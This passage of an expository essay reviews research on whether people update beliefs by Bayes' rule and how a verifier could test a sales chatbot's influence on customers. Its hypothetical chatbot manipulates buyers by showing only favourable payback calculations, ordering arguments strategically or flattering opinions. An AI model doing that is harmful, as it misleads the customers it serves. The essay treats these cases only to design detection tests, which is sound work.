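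Lord and colleagues recorded changes of belief after each study, so the order of the studies provides a weaker test of the network. If the unfavourable study comes first, the network predicts that Alice will go from 80% to 67% and then to 88%, and Bob from 20% to 7% and then to 12%. The real groups' confidence also fell and then rose. But when the unfavourable study came second, supporters became slightly more confident after reading it, which the network does not predict. Lord and colleagues did not report how much the answers varied, so this increase may be noise.

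Jern and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they supplied the missing beliefs. They showed 417 people a chart of how many earlier patients had each of four diseases, and then two conflicting test results. The diseases fell into two classes, and a Bayesian should have become either more certain or less certain of the class she first favoured, depending on which diseases the tests named.

Among people reminded that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% of a control group whose tests cancelled out. When they should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of controls. Without the reminder, the most common response among people who should have become more certain was to become less certain. The groups shifted in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but many individuals got it wrong. The researchers could tell only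 because they had supplied the prior and the structure of the problem.

Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, objects that these models explain why people move apart but not why they do so predictably. By the martingale property, a Bayesian's current belief must equal the belief she expects to hold later. *Rational Polarization* applies the objection to both Jern and colleagues and Benoît and Dubra, and notes that people can often foresee which way their choices will shift their opinions. Such predictability could separate the two explanations, but only if the participants themselves, and not just the experimenter, can predict the shift, because their models of the evidence may differ from the experimenter's.

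### Good news and bad news

In an influential study of optimism, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of misfortunes such as burglary or Alzheimer's disease, told them the average risk, and asked again. People revised their estimates more when the average was below their first estimate than when it was above it, as if they gave more weight to good news than to bad.

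Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that the pattern could be a statistical artifact. One problem is that the design classifies news as good or bad by comparing the average risk with a person's estimate of her own risk, when it should compare the average with what she had thought the average was. Suppose a woman who exercises a lot puts the average risk of a disease at 25% and her own at 10%. The researchers tell her that the average is 20%. Since 20% is more than 10%, they count this as bad news. But she has just learned that the disease is rarer than she thought. If she still believes exercise lowers her risk by the same proportion, then under Bayes' rule her estimate of her own risk should fall from 10% to about 8%. The data would then show her lowering her estimate after bad news, which would be mistaken for optimism.

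Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that unbiased Bayesians can produce the asymmetry, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the bias survives these criticisms. Measuring people's beliefs about the average helps but doesn't remove all the ambiguity, because people may also differ in how much they think the average applies to them.

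Barron (2018), in *Belief updating*, avoided both problems by telling participants the prior and the likelihoods. They knew that one urn held five blue balls and three red, and the other held five red and three blue. In each of five rounds, they learned the probability that the computer had chosen the mostly blue urn, which ranged from 1/6 to 5/6, and then saw five draws from the chosen urn. After each draw, they reported an updated probability. A blue ball has a likelihood ratio of 5/3, so someone who started at 1/6 should move to 1/4 after seeing one. For two of the three groups, the mostly blue urn paid £10 and the other paid 10 pence, so a blue ball was good news. The third group had no stake in which urn was chosen.

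The analysis allows for several departures from Bayes' rule at once:

log posterior odds = δ × log prior odds ± γ × log(5/3)

The sign is plus for a blue ball and minus for a red one. Bayes' rule requires δ and γ to be 1, and an optimist would have a larger γ for good news than for bad. The published version of *Belief updating* reports that the average γ of the 222 participants did not differ significantly from 1 for either kind of news. Without using the formula, it also compares people who had equivalent information but different stakes. None of the 45 comparisons was statistically significant. Individual values of γ ranged from about 0 to 3.5, so an average close to Bayes' rule is weak evidence of how any one person updates.

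The result doesn't refute Sharot and colleagues, since people might update impartially about urns but optimistically about their health. *Belief updating* lists three economics papers that found stronger reactions to good news, three that found stronger reactions to bad news, and four that, like its own experiment, found no difference. According to Barron, Coutts attributed an apparent asymmetry in one of these papers to the low probability of the good outcome, which made good signals scarce, rather than to what people wanted. So even in a laboratory, the effect of an uncontrolled prior can be mistaken for wishful thinking.

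### Political motives

*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* (Kahan, 2016) describes political bias in terms of Bayes' rule. A politically motivated person still follows the rule, but she picks the likelihood ratio that keeps her beliefs in line with those of her group. Kahan notes that Bayes' rule does not forbid this.

Kahan does not trust simple before-and-after studies either. He gives a hypothetical example with three Democrats and three Republicans, who all think a study is three times as probable if humans are the main cause of climate change as if they are not. Two of the Republicans have already read the study, so reading it again does not change their beliefs. The Democrats' average belief rises from 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%. The gap between the parties grows from 38 points to 55, although nobody has slanted the evidence.

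Kahan's preferred design keeps the material the same and changes what it means for the group. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) showed people a distinguished scientist's credentials and told half that the scientist considered a risk such as climate change high, and half that the scientist considered it low. People were much more willing to call the scientist an expert if the stated position was the usual one in their own cultural group. In another experiment, people who watched a film of a protest disagreed about whether the protesters had blocked passers-by, depending on which cause they thought the protest was for.

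Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) that many of the standard designs cannot isolate motive. Changing the scientist's position also changes how well it fits participants' existing beliefs, and Tappin and colleagues conclude that such differences confound the results.

For example, suppose real experts are right about climate change 90% of the time and everyone else is right half the time. Two people both think there is an 80% chance that a professor is a real expert. The professor then says that humans are not the main cause of climate change. The first person is 90% sure that humans are the main cause. She thinks an expert would say this with probability 18% and a non-expert with probability 50%, so she lowers her estimate that the professor is an expert to 59%. The second person is only 10% sure that humans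 are the main cause, and raises the same estimate to 87%.

Their ratings of the professor differ by 28 points, though neither has any political motive. They agree about the weight of the evidence, because both think the professor's statement is about 4.6 times as probable if humans are not the main cause of climate change as if they are. The first person doubts the professor but still drops from 90% to 66% confidence that humans are the main cause. So Kahan's inference that the two sides gave the evidence different weights does not follow from the gap in ratings.

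Another of Kahan's examples is harder to explain by priors alone. People with strong free-market views found evidence of climate change more convincing after they read about geoengineering, a technological remedy that might make emission limits unnecessary. People with anti-market views found the evidence less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading that limits should be stricter. Since geoengineering has no bearing on whether climate change is real, Kahan takes this as a sign of motivated reasoning. A critic could still argue that the reading changed other beliefs, such as beliefs about who was presenting the evidence and why.

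Lilley and Wheaton (2024), in *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, tried another way of removing the motive. They gave one group a fact relevant to a political belief and asked what they now believed. They gave another group the same fact as a hypothetical and asked what they would believe if it were true. The first group's beliefs shifted less than the second group said theirs would, especially when the fact was unwelcome. Motivated resistance would explain this, but so would ordinary doubt about whether the fact was true, since only the second group was asked to assume it was.

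*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) probably reports the cleanest recent test, which looks at the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian who receives a party's endorsement and a separate reason for or against a policy adds the log likelihood ratio of each to her log prior odds, so the order doesn't matter. The order still wouldn't matter if the endorsement changed how she read the reason, as long as she ended up knowing both. But someone who wants her party to be right may dismiss a reason against its position if she already knows that position, and may not reconsider the reason if she learns the position later.

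In the first study, 1,500 Americans considered real ballot propositions that had supporters in both parties. An endorsement from their own party rather than the other party raised people's stated chance of voting for a proposition by about 12 points. This was more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour rather than one against. People also found reasons more persuasive when they agreed with them. Both results look like partisan bias, but they could instead come from a sincere belief that one's own party usually supports better policies. Seeing the endorsement first did not increase its effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than one point.

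In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned another 1,500 people to argue for or against a proposition. The two sides ended up about 7 points apart when people learned their side only after reading the information, and nearly 12 points apart when they knew it from the start. An exploratory analysis suggests that about half of the extra difference built up during reading, as if people were giving more weight to material they could use.

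The order effect is a departure from Bayes' rule that is hard to explain with any choice of prior and likelihoods for the information itself. Motive is a likely cause, but people may instead remember some things better in one order than in the other. If the result carries over to sales, a chatbot might gain an unwarranted advantage by asking a customer to make the case for a home battery before showing her any payback calculation.

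The null result in the first study is more limited. Little and Nunnari deliberately chose propositions without strong party ties, and the test can't detect a motive that affects only a person's prior. Someone who starts at 60% because she wants a claim to be true responds to every later message exactly like someone who starts at 60% because of good evidence. Little and Nunnari note that such a motive is nearly impossible to detect with any design, and *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning From Bayesian Updating* (Little, 2025) treats the problem formally.

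Researchers disagree about how common partisan bias is. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, argues that party loyalty leads people to embrace biased beliefs. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's political beliefs with an unbiased Bayesian benchmark and found that more analytic thinkers came closer to it, contrary to the idea that cleverness makes political bias worse. Onishi (2026), in *Little Room for Motivated Reasoning?*, used a national survey that happened to be under way when a video was released in the Partygate scandal, which concerned gatherings in the British government during the pandemic lockdowns. After the release, even supporters of the governing party rated the government lower. This is evidence against a partisan motive so strong that no facts could overcome it, but a weaker motive could have reduced the drop without anyone being able to tell.

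### Just-so stories

In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) complained more generally that researchers who model the mind as Bayesian can adjust the priors, likelihoods and assumed goals after seeing the data, so a good fit is weak evidence for the theory. The title refers to Kipling's tales, which invent a history to explain a known result, such as the leopard's spots. Bowers and Davis also argued that simpler, non-Bayesian models often predict behaviour just as well.

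Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs* that this misdescribes what the models are for. They see Bayesian modelling as a framework for working out what problem the mind is solving and what a good solution would look like, not as a claim that people are optimal. A single experiment cannot refute the whole framework, but researchers can test each model built within it and compare it with specific rivals.

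The polarization research offers evidence for both sides. The Alice and Bob network fits a known result with assumptions that nobody had checked, much as Bowers and Davis feared. The disease experiment tested a prediction made in advance, which failed for many individuals. *Rational Irrationality* falls in between, since it fits Bayesian networks to experimental data on climate beliefs to identify what polarizes people. A network that fits well is a candidate explanation, but somebody still has to measure whether people hold the beliefs it assigns to them.

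Jern and colleagues also considered whether anyone could be shown to be irrational if some set of background beliefs could always justify how they respond to evidence. Their counterexample is a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green. No Bayesian could do this, for the same reason that no Bayesian could become more confident whichever of its three known replies a chatbot gave.

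The reply by Griffiths and colleagues is reasonable for psychologists, who can drop a model when a rival predicts better. But it offers little help to a verifier, who must judge a single customer's move from 30% to 75% with no later prediction to check.

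## What can be tested when neither the prior nor the likelihood is known?

A verifier can learn almost nothing about whether a person follows Bayes' rule from one change of belief, but he can learn more from many changes taken together. Bayes' rule restricts how beliefs behave on average, and he can check some of these restrictions using only people's stated beliefs or their choices. For most of the tests he still has to ask people what they believe at the start, but he doesn't have to know whether those beliefs were reasonable or what likelihoods people assigned to the messages.

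### The martingale property

Suppose, as before, that the customer who starts at 30% gives a favourable payback calculation a probability of 70% if the battery will pay for itself and 10% if it won't. She then expects to see one with probability 28%, and it would take her to 75%. An unfavourable calculation would take her to 12.5%. Before the chat, the belief she expects to hold afterwards is

0.28 × 75% + 0.72 × 12.5% = 30%

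A Bayesian's prior for a claim equals the average of her posteriors after each possible message, weighted by the probability she assigns to that message. This is the martingale property, and it holds for any likelihoods. The probability she assigns to a message, multiplied by her posterior after it, is her probability that the message arrives and the claim is true. Adding these products over all possible messages gives her total probability that the claim is true, which is her prior.

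The simplest test averages the change in belief over many cases and checks whether the result is close to zero.

### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a different test from the same property. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in belief. It measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current belief, so uncertainty is 0.25 at a belief of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people whose beliefs move a lot should, on average, become more certain.

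The proof is short. If a belief goes from p to q in one step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The expected value of q is p by the martingale property, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Adding up the steps extends the result to a whole conversation. If the person always ends up certain one way or the other, the final uncertainty is zero, and expected movement must equal the starting value of p(1 − p) whatever process produced the messages.

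Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two fair coins land one after the other and wonders whether both will be heads:

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so expected movement is 3/16, which is 1/4 × 3/4.

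The identity limits how much one person's belief can plausibly move. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 0.25. The probability that their movement exceeds 5 is at most 5%, because otherwise those cases alone would bring the average above 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin lower this cutoff to 2.69 by also bounding the variance of movement, and to 2.065 with a longer proof. Their numerical calculations suggest that the true cutoff is about 1.31.

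For a customer who starts at 30%, the variance method gives a cutoff of about 2.5. Her jump to 75% is a movement of only 0.2, so she would have to swing between 30% and 75% thirteen times before a verifier could reject the hypothesis that she is Bayesian.

Too little movement is harder to detect. Suppose the chatbot raises her belief from 30% to 75% in 45 steps of one point each. Her movement is then 0.0045, a fifth of the reduction in her uncertainty. But a Bayesian can behave like this too. Augenblick and Rabin describe a voter who thinks a politician has an even chance of reaching election day without a gaffe. Each day without one raises the voter's confidence slightly, so half the time the belief rises to certainty in steps so small that total movement is close to zero. A single conversation therefore can't show that someone's belief moved too little to be Bayesian.

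### Forecasters, baseball and betting

Pooling many conversations gives a much stronger test. The verifier subtracts the reduction in uncertainty from the movement at each step and checks whether the average difference is zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend doing this only when total movement is at least 3, since the statistics are unreliable with many tiny changes. Their working paper applies the test to three datasets, and the version published in 2021 covers the same three kinds of beliefs. These are the working paper's results:

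| Source of beliefs | Size of dataset | Movement as a share of uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 3,408 people, 291 geopolitical events | 120% |
| Fangraphs, a baseball algorithm | 11,753 games | 93% |
| Betfair, a betting market | 286,257 sporting events | 105% |

The forecasters' probabilities moved 20% too much. Forecasters whose probabilities moved too much in the first half of a year tended to show the same excess in the second half. The correlation was 0.71 among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, so the excess looks like a stable trait. Fangraphs estimates a team's chance of winning from similar situations in past games, and its estimates moved slightly too little. Betfair's excess movement fell to about 1% when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades.

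Brown and Chan (2025), in *How Much Can I Make*, found a much larger excess in a national survey of wage expectations, where movement was 518% of the reduction in uncertainty. Their simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain the excess.

Measurement error can still distort the results when people mark their beliefs on a slider, because random errors in the answers look like movement. If a customer's answers vary around her real belief with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the errors add 0.02 to the excess at each step. The forecasters' average excess was only 0.0137. The test also requires a claim that can be assigned a probability. If the verifier asks how many years the battery will take to pay for itself and records only her best guess, he can't rule out that she is Bayesian, however erratic her answers are, unless he also knows how uncertain she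 was or what range of answers she considered possible.

As a detector of influence, the movement test has a surprising weakness. Suppose a chatbot pushes everyone it talks to toward buying:

| Everyone's change of belief | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 75% | 0.2025 | 0.0225 |
| 50% → 75% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 60% → 90% | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The first group seems to overreact strongly, the second passes perfectly and the third seems stubborn, although the chatbot pushed all three the same way. The movement test measures whether beliefs tend to return toward 50%, so it helps find people who overreact to news or forget what they knew. The simple average of belief changes is better at finding a push in one direction. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, 100 people who should have started at 50% started at 60%. The simple average detected the problem 52% of the time,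 while the movement test detected it 6% of the time, about its false-alarm rate.

Opposite errors can also cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If a chatbot gave its users both kinds of evidence, their average reaction might be close to the Bayesian one.

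### What a failed test establishes

A group can fail all of these tests even if everyone in it follows Bayes' rule. Molavi points out that the martingale property holds under a person's own model of the evidence, but a verifier can average only over messages the real process sends. A test of this property is therefore valid only if people have correct beliefs about how the messages arise.

The chatbot that shows a favourable calculation whenever it has one among three illustrates the objection. Customers think it picks a calculation at random, so they expect a favourable one 28% of the time. If the battery pays off for 30% of them, they actually receive one 48% of the time. Their average belief after the chat is

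0.48 × 75% + 0.52 × 12.5% ≈ 43%

They have drifted up 13 points without anyone making a mistake in applying Bayes' rule.

This is a serious objection if the aim is to find out whether people are Bayesian. It matters less for a guarantee about influence, because a verifier would want to detect a chatbot that exploits its customers' mistaken trust. But an honest chatbot can produce nearly the same drift. Suppose it really does pick at random, but the customers are too pessimistic, because the battery pays off for 60% of them. Favourable calculations arrive 46% of the time, and the average belief rises from 30% to 41%. These customers meet the true-model standard, since they read every message correctly, but they fail the martingale test because their prior was wrong.

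So a failed test shows that at least one of three assumptions is false: people follow Bayes' rule, they understand how the messages arise, and their priors match how often such claims turn out to be true. A verifier who later learns which batteries paid off can check the priors separately. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) shows how to compare beliefs with outcomes even when the two come from different datasets. People in the paper's data were right on average about their future earnings, but the full comparison rejected the hypothesis that their expectations were rational. For yes-or-no claims, the paper's condition requires only that the average belief equal the share of claims that turn out to be true.

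Augenblick and Rabin note that someone who ignores a message still passes their test, because her beliefs look like those of a person who never received it. The test could therefore miss a chatbot that persuaded customers to disregard good evidence against batteries, even though the candidate guarantee was meant to rule out such persuasion.

### One true fact can move everybody

The average in the martingale property is over ways the world might be, but it is easily mistaken for an average over people. Suppose everyone gives a 30% chance to the claim that the government has extended a subsidy for home batteries. A chatbot then truthfully tells them all that it has, and everyone's belief rises to nearly 100%. Each person had a 30% chance of hearing this and a 70% chance of hearing the opposite, so nobody has violated the martingale property. But a verifier who averages over people will find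 a rise of nearly 70 points and may accuse the chatbot of manipulation.

Weaker evidence has a similar effect. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) cites a proof by Francetich and Kreps that, if a claim is true, a Bayesian's expected posterior is higher than her prior. Suppose a thousand people each have a private chat about the same claim, start at 30%, and correctly give a favourable message a probability of 70% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. They will end at 56% on average if the claim is true and 19% if it is false. Weighting these averages by 0.3 and 0.7 gives 30%, as the martingale property requires, but the verifier will see only one of them. Adding a million people would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

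To average over ways the world might be, the verifier needs many claims whose truth does not depend on the same facts. The table shows what he gains by spreading the same thousand conversations over more topics, assuming 30% of the claims are true. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the average change of belief.

| Independent topics | Conversations per topic | Standard error |
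|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 17.2 points |
| 25 | 40 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9 points |

He could never tell a bias of 5 points from chance at the usual 95% level with only one topic. He would need about 50 topics, or more than 300 if the messages settled each claim completely, as in the subsidy example.

A company that sells one product may have few independent topics. Whether a battery pays for itself depends partly on the house, but a jump in electricity prices can make batteries worthwhile for every customer at once, so a thousand customers in the same year may amount to only a few independent topics. Augenblick and Rabin had nearly 600,000 forecasts but only 291 events, and they calculated their standard errors to allow for people reacting to the same news. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues can extend their test to shocks that affect everyone, but this requires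 further assumptions about the shocks.

Researchers have begun to apply martingale tests to language models' own stated beliefs. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared the belief a model expressed at the start of its reasoning with the belief it expressed at the end, on forecasting questions, contested opinions and academic papers under review. Their score is the slope b in the regression

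change of belief = a + b × initial belief

A positive slope means models that start out confident become more confident, which the researchers call entrenchment. They found entrenchment in many models, and higher scores went with less accurate forecasts. That link with accuracy makes the score useful, even though Molavi's objection applies to it too. A Bayesian with a mistaken model of the evidence could also have a positive slope.

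*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the score to language-model agents that choose experiments, to test whether they use all the information they already have. A verifier applying the score to chatbot users would also need to check the intercept, a, because a chatbot that raised every user's belief by 10 points would produce a slope of zero and get a perfect score.

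### The same evidence by two routes

Another kind of test compares people's beliefs after the same evidence has reached them in different ways. Little and Nunnari's test for partisan bias relied on order independence, which means that a Bayesian reaches the same belief whatever order the messages come in, if the meaning of each message doesn't depend on its place in the order.

A related property is prior sufficiency, which means that a person's updated belief should contain everything relevant from the earlier evidence. A customer who reached 60% after a long chat should therefore react to the next payback calculation exactly as she would have if she had started at 60%.

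Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested both properties on the same people. Participants received four signals about which of two states was true and stated a belief after each. In a separate task, they received a prior and a single signal. Sarnoff could then compare a person who had reached 60% through her own updating with the same person when she was given 60% as a prior.

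Between a quarter and a third of participants violated order independence. They overreacted when the latest signal conflicted with the earlier ones, and their final beliefs were 25 to 57 points lower when the conflicting signal came last. Prior sufficiency failed across the whole population. People reached more extreme beliefs after a sequence of signals than when they received a prior that summarized the same information, and the gap was as large as 15 points, about the effect of an extra signal. Even two signals that cancelled out could change beliefs, which were 4 to 10 points higher when people had seen more signals but the overall evidence was the same.

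If people respond to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot could gain influence by spreading its evidence over many messages, or by ending with the argument people are meant to remember. A verifier could detect this by randomly varying the order and number of messages while keeping the content the same. The verifier would not need to know how strong the evidence was, or what anyone should have concluded from it.

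However, he would need to assume something about the customer's model of the evidence. If she thinks salespeople open with their best argument, she can reasonably take a weak opening as bad news, so the same messages in a different order are different evidence to her. A long chat may also change her opinion of the chatbot as well as of the battery. Even if she is Bayesian, she will then react to the next message differently from someone who has just arrived at the same belief about the battery. In Sarnoff's experiment the signals were independent draws, so neither their order nor the earlier signals changed what a new one meant.

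Both tests would also miss misplaced trust. A customer who gives every message twice the log likelihood ratio it should have passes both, because she reaches the same wrong belief whatever order the messages come in, and her reaction to each new message depends only on her current belief.

### People who start out disagreeing

Kartik and colleagues consider how one Bayesian should expect evidence to change another's belief. Suppose Anne gives the battery a 60% chance of paying for itself and Bob gives it 30%, and both know that the chatbot picks its calculation at random. Anne thinks there is a 46% chance that Bob will see a favourable calculation, so she expects his belief to rise to 41% on average. Bob expects Anne's to fall to about 50% on average. Each expects the evidence to move the other's belief towards their own, and expects more informative evidence to move it further.

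Both people also expect their disagreement to shrink. The theorem covers all yes-or-no claims and extends to quantities if the priors and signals satisfy certain ordering conditions. A single message can still widen the gap. For example, if one person starts at 5% and the other at 1%, a message with a likelihood ratio of 7 moves them to 27% and 7%.

A verifier could use this to look for chatbots that drive people apart, for example by flattering each user's existing opinion. If the gap between two users widened on average over many independent topics, and the share of claims that turned out true lay between their priors, the users could not both be Bayesians who share a correct model of the evidence. If the share lay outside that range, the test could raise a false alarm. For example, if 30% of the claims were true, the gap between users who start each topic at 5% and 1% would grow from 4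 points to about 7 on average, even if both knew exactly how the chatbot picks its calculations. A widening gap might also be innocent because people can move apart when they disagree about a side issue that affects what the evidence means, as Alice and Bob do in Jern and colleagues' example.

A chatbot that leads everyone to the same false belief would pass the test, since it removes disagreement. The theorem is also about what people expect of each other, so testing it directly would require asking people what they expect. Agranov and Detkova have run laboratory experiments on how people think others revise their beliefs.

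### What purchases reveal

Sometimes the only data are the customers' choices. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2025) study an analyst who sees how often people take each action but not whether the action was right. In one example, the analyst knows how often a judge grants bail overall, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who would go on to reoffend. They work out which combinations of priors and payoffs could produce the observed rate if the person learns something and then chooses sensibly.

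Suppose customers buy a battery whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of paying for itself, and 40% of them buy. Their average belief after the chat must then be at least 0.4 × 50% = 20% and at most 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%. By the martingale property, any prior between 20% and 70% is consistent with these sales.

If the verifier knows that the prior is 30%, he can also work out the largest share of customers a chatbot could sell to if they were Bayesians who understood how it chooses its messages. The limit is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. The chatbot with three calculations sells to 48%, because everyone who sees a favourable one raises their belief to 75% and buys. This is within the limit, though far more than the 28% who would buy if the chatbot picked a calculation at random. A chatbot with ten calculations would sell to 76%, and the verifier would catch it. Since the limit comes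 from the martingale property, he would again need to rule out a single fact, such as a new subsidy, that made batteries worthwhile for everyone.

The analyst also has to know the payoffs, which determine when a purchase is worthwhile. Doval and colleagues note that if the analyst can choose both the prior and the payoffs, he can explain any pattern of choices by assuming that people were indifferent from the start. If a customer's prior was 30% and she was willing to buy at 30%, she was already indifferent before the chat began, so the analyst can't infer the chatbot's influence from its sales.

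Longer records of choices do not solve the problem. In Deb and Renou's example, the two employers' choices refuted the assumption that they had the same beliefs about each applicant. But Deb and Renou also observe in *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* that any beliefs that explain a finite set of choices could have come from Bayesian updating, so people with shared beliefs could be forming them by any method.

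## Can a person's prior be elicited accurately enough?

The candidate guarantee applies to individuals, so a verifier needs to know each person's prior, meaning the probabilities they held before the message. Elicitation means getting people to state their probabilities, by questions, bets or scored reports. The answers are never exact, and modest errors in a prior can become large errors in the verifier's calculations.

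The customer's move from 30% to 75% fits Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 7. If she said 30% but really started at 20%, the ratio would have to be 12, and if she started at 40%, only 4.5. Near 0% or 100%, an error of one point does about as much damage as an error of ten points does here:

| Prior she states | Prior she really held | Likelihood ratio that takes her to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 12 |
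| 30% | 30% | 7 |
| 30% | 40% | 4.5 |
| 2% | 1% | 297 |
| 2% | 2% | 147 |
| 2% | 3% | 97 |

An error of d in a probability p shifts the log odds by about d / [p(1 − p)]. With a tolerance of 0.2, an error of about 4 points in a stated prior of 30% uses up the whole tolerance. At 10%, an error of less than 2 points is enough, and at 1%, an error of 0.2 points is enough. The verifier also needs the posterior, which has its own errors. If the tolerance is split equally between the two reports, this customer has to state each belief to within about 2 points. Even that is lenient, because errors of this size could make someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly appear to be at the limit of the tolerance.

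### Asking for a percentage

The simplest method is to ask the person for the chance, from 0 to 100, that the battery will pay for itself. The Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, has asked such questions for many years about topics including health, inheritances and the stock market. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined the answers from 2002 to 2014. Respondents could give any whole number, but only about one answer in a thousand was a number between 26 and 74 that was not a multiple of 5. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, which helps a little because small errors matter most near the ends.

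An answer of 50 is especially hard to interpret. When the survey asked whether the stock market would be higher in a year, a third of the answers were exactly 50, and some researchers suspect that people answer 50 to say they have no idea.

Giustinelli and colleagues propose replacing each answer with an interval, whose width depends on how the same person rounds elsewhere in the survey. If the customer rounds to the nearest 10, her 30% could mean anything from 25% to 35%, and the likelihood ratio could be anything from 5.6 to 9. Even if she rounds both her prior and posterior to the nearest 5, the change in her log odds could be wrong by as much as 0.26. Inferring someone's rounding habits also takes a lot of data. The survey collected more than 100 answers per person on average, and few people shopping for a battery would answer that many questions.

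### Paying for accurate answers

Economists often pay people for accuracy, using a scoring rule that compares the stated probability with what happens. Under the quadratic scoring rule, someone who states a probability r earns 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and 1 − r² if it is false. *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs* (2021) used this formula, multiplied by 100, to award people points for judging whether messages they received were true.

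If the person's real belief is p, her expected score is

p × [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − r²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

Only the last term depends on her answer. It penalizes her by the square of the difference between what she says and what she believes, so she does best by telling the truth.

This argument assumes that she wants the highest score on average. Someone who dislikes risk might prefer to say 50%, which earns 0.75 whether or not the claim is true. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) solves this problem by fixing the prize and letting the answer affect only the chance of winning it. Suppose the customer says 30%. Her squared error is 0.49 if the battery pays for itself and 0.09 if it doesn't. A computer then picks a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins if her error is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is 51% in the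 first case and 91% in the second, or 79% overall if 30% is what she believes. Any other answer would lower her overall chance. Her attitude to risk makes no difference because she either wins the prize or doesn't.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people do not respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. They told students the probability that a randomly selected urn was red and asked them to report it, so every student knew the right answer. Among students who could see how each possible answer would affect their chances of winning, 41.5% of reports were false. Among those told only that accurate answers gave them the best chance of winning, 21.7% were false. When the right answer was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3% respectively.

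The false reports of the better-informed students were off by 17 percentage points on average and tended to err toward 50%. An error of that size would turn the customer's 30% into 47% and reduce the implied likelihood ratio from 7 to 3.4.

The likely reason is that a wrong report barely lowers the chance of winning. Someone who should say 80% but says 70% lowers her overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, while her chance in the less likely case rises from 36% to 51%. Several students wrote that they had stayed at or near 50% because reporting 50% guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. A calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning removed the pull toward 50%, but about a third of reports were still false. The older quadratic rule also produced more false reports when people could see the payoffs.

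Another group started without the payoff details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. A verifier who paid customers for a report after every message and showed them the results might therefore teach them to hedge.

Paying for accuracy may not be worth the effort online either. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) found that the binarized rule took people longer and led to larger errors than asking them without payment. An earlier comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon), found no difference in average accuracy between methods that pay for accuracy and a flat fee.

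A further, practical obstacle in the battery case is that nobody will know for up to ten years whether the claim is true. Some methods avoid this wait by scoring each person's answers against other people's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a critical review, accepts that these scoring incentives change what people report but finds serious faults in several of the studies. A change in people's answers is also not evidence that the answers became more accurate.

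### How the question divides the possibilities

People's answers also depend on how the question divides up the outcomes. In *Compressed Beliefs*, Zihlmann (2026) asked people how likely they were to rank first in a group of four. People asked only for the probabilities of ranking first and not ranking first on average put 38% on first place, while people asked for the probability of each of the four ranks put 22% on it. Both groups had the same incentives, and neither was shown the payoff details that had distorted answers in Danz and colleagues' study.

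Zihlmann describes a stated belief as a mixture:

stated belief = (1 − α) × real belief + α × default

The default gives every listed outcome an equal chance, so it is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for a question with four ranks. Dividing the difference between the two averages by the difference between the defaults gives an α of about 0.64. Removing the default's contribution from either average gives a real belief of about 17%, and people who had seemed overconfident turn out to be underconfident.

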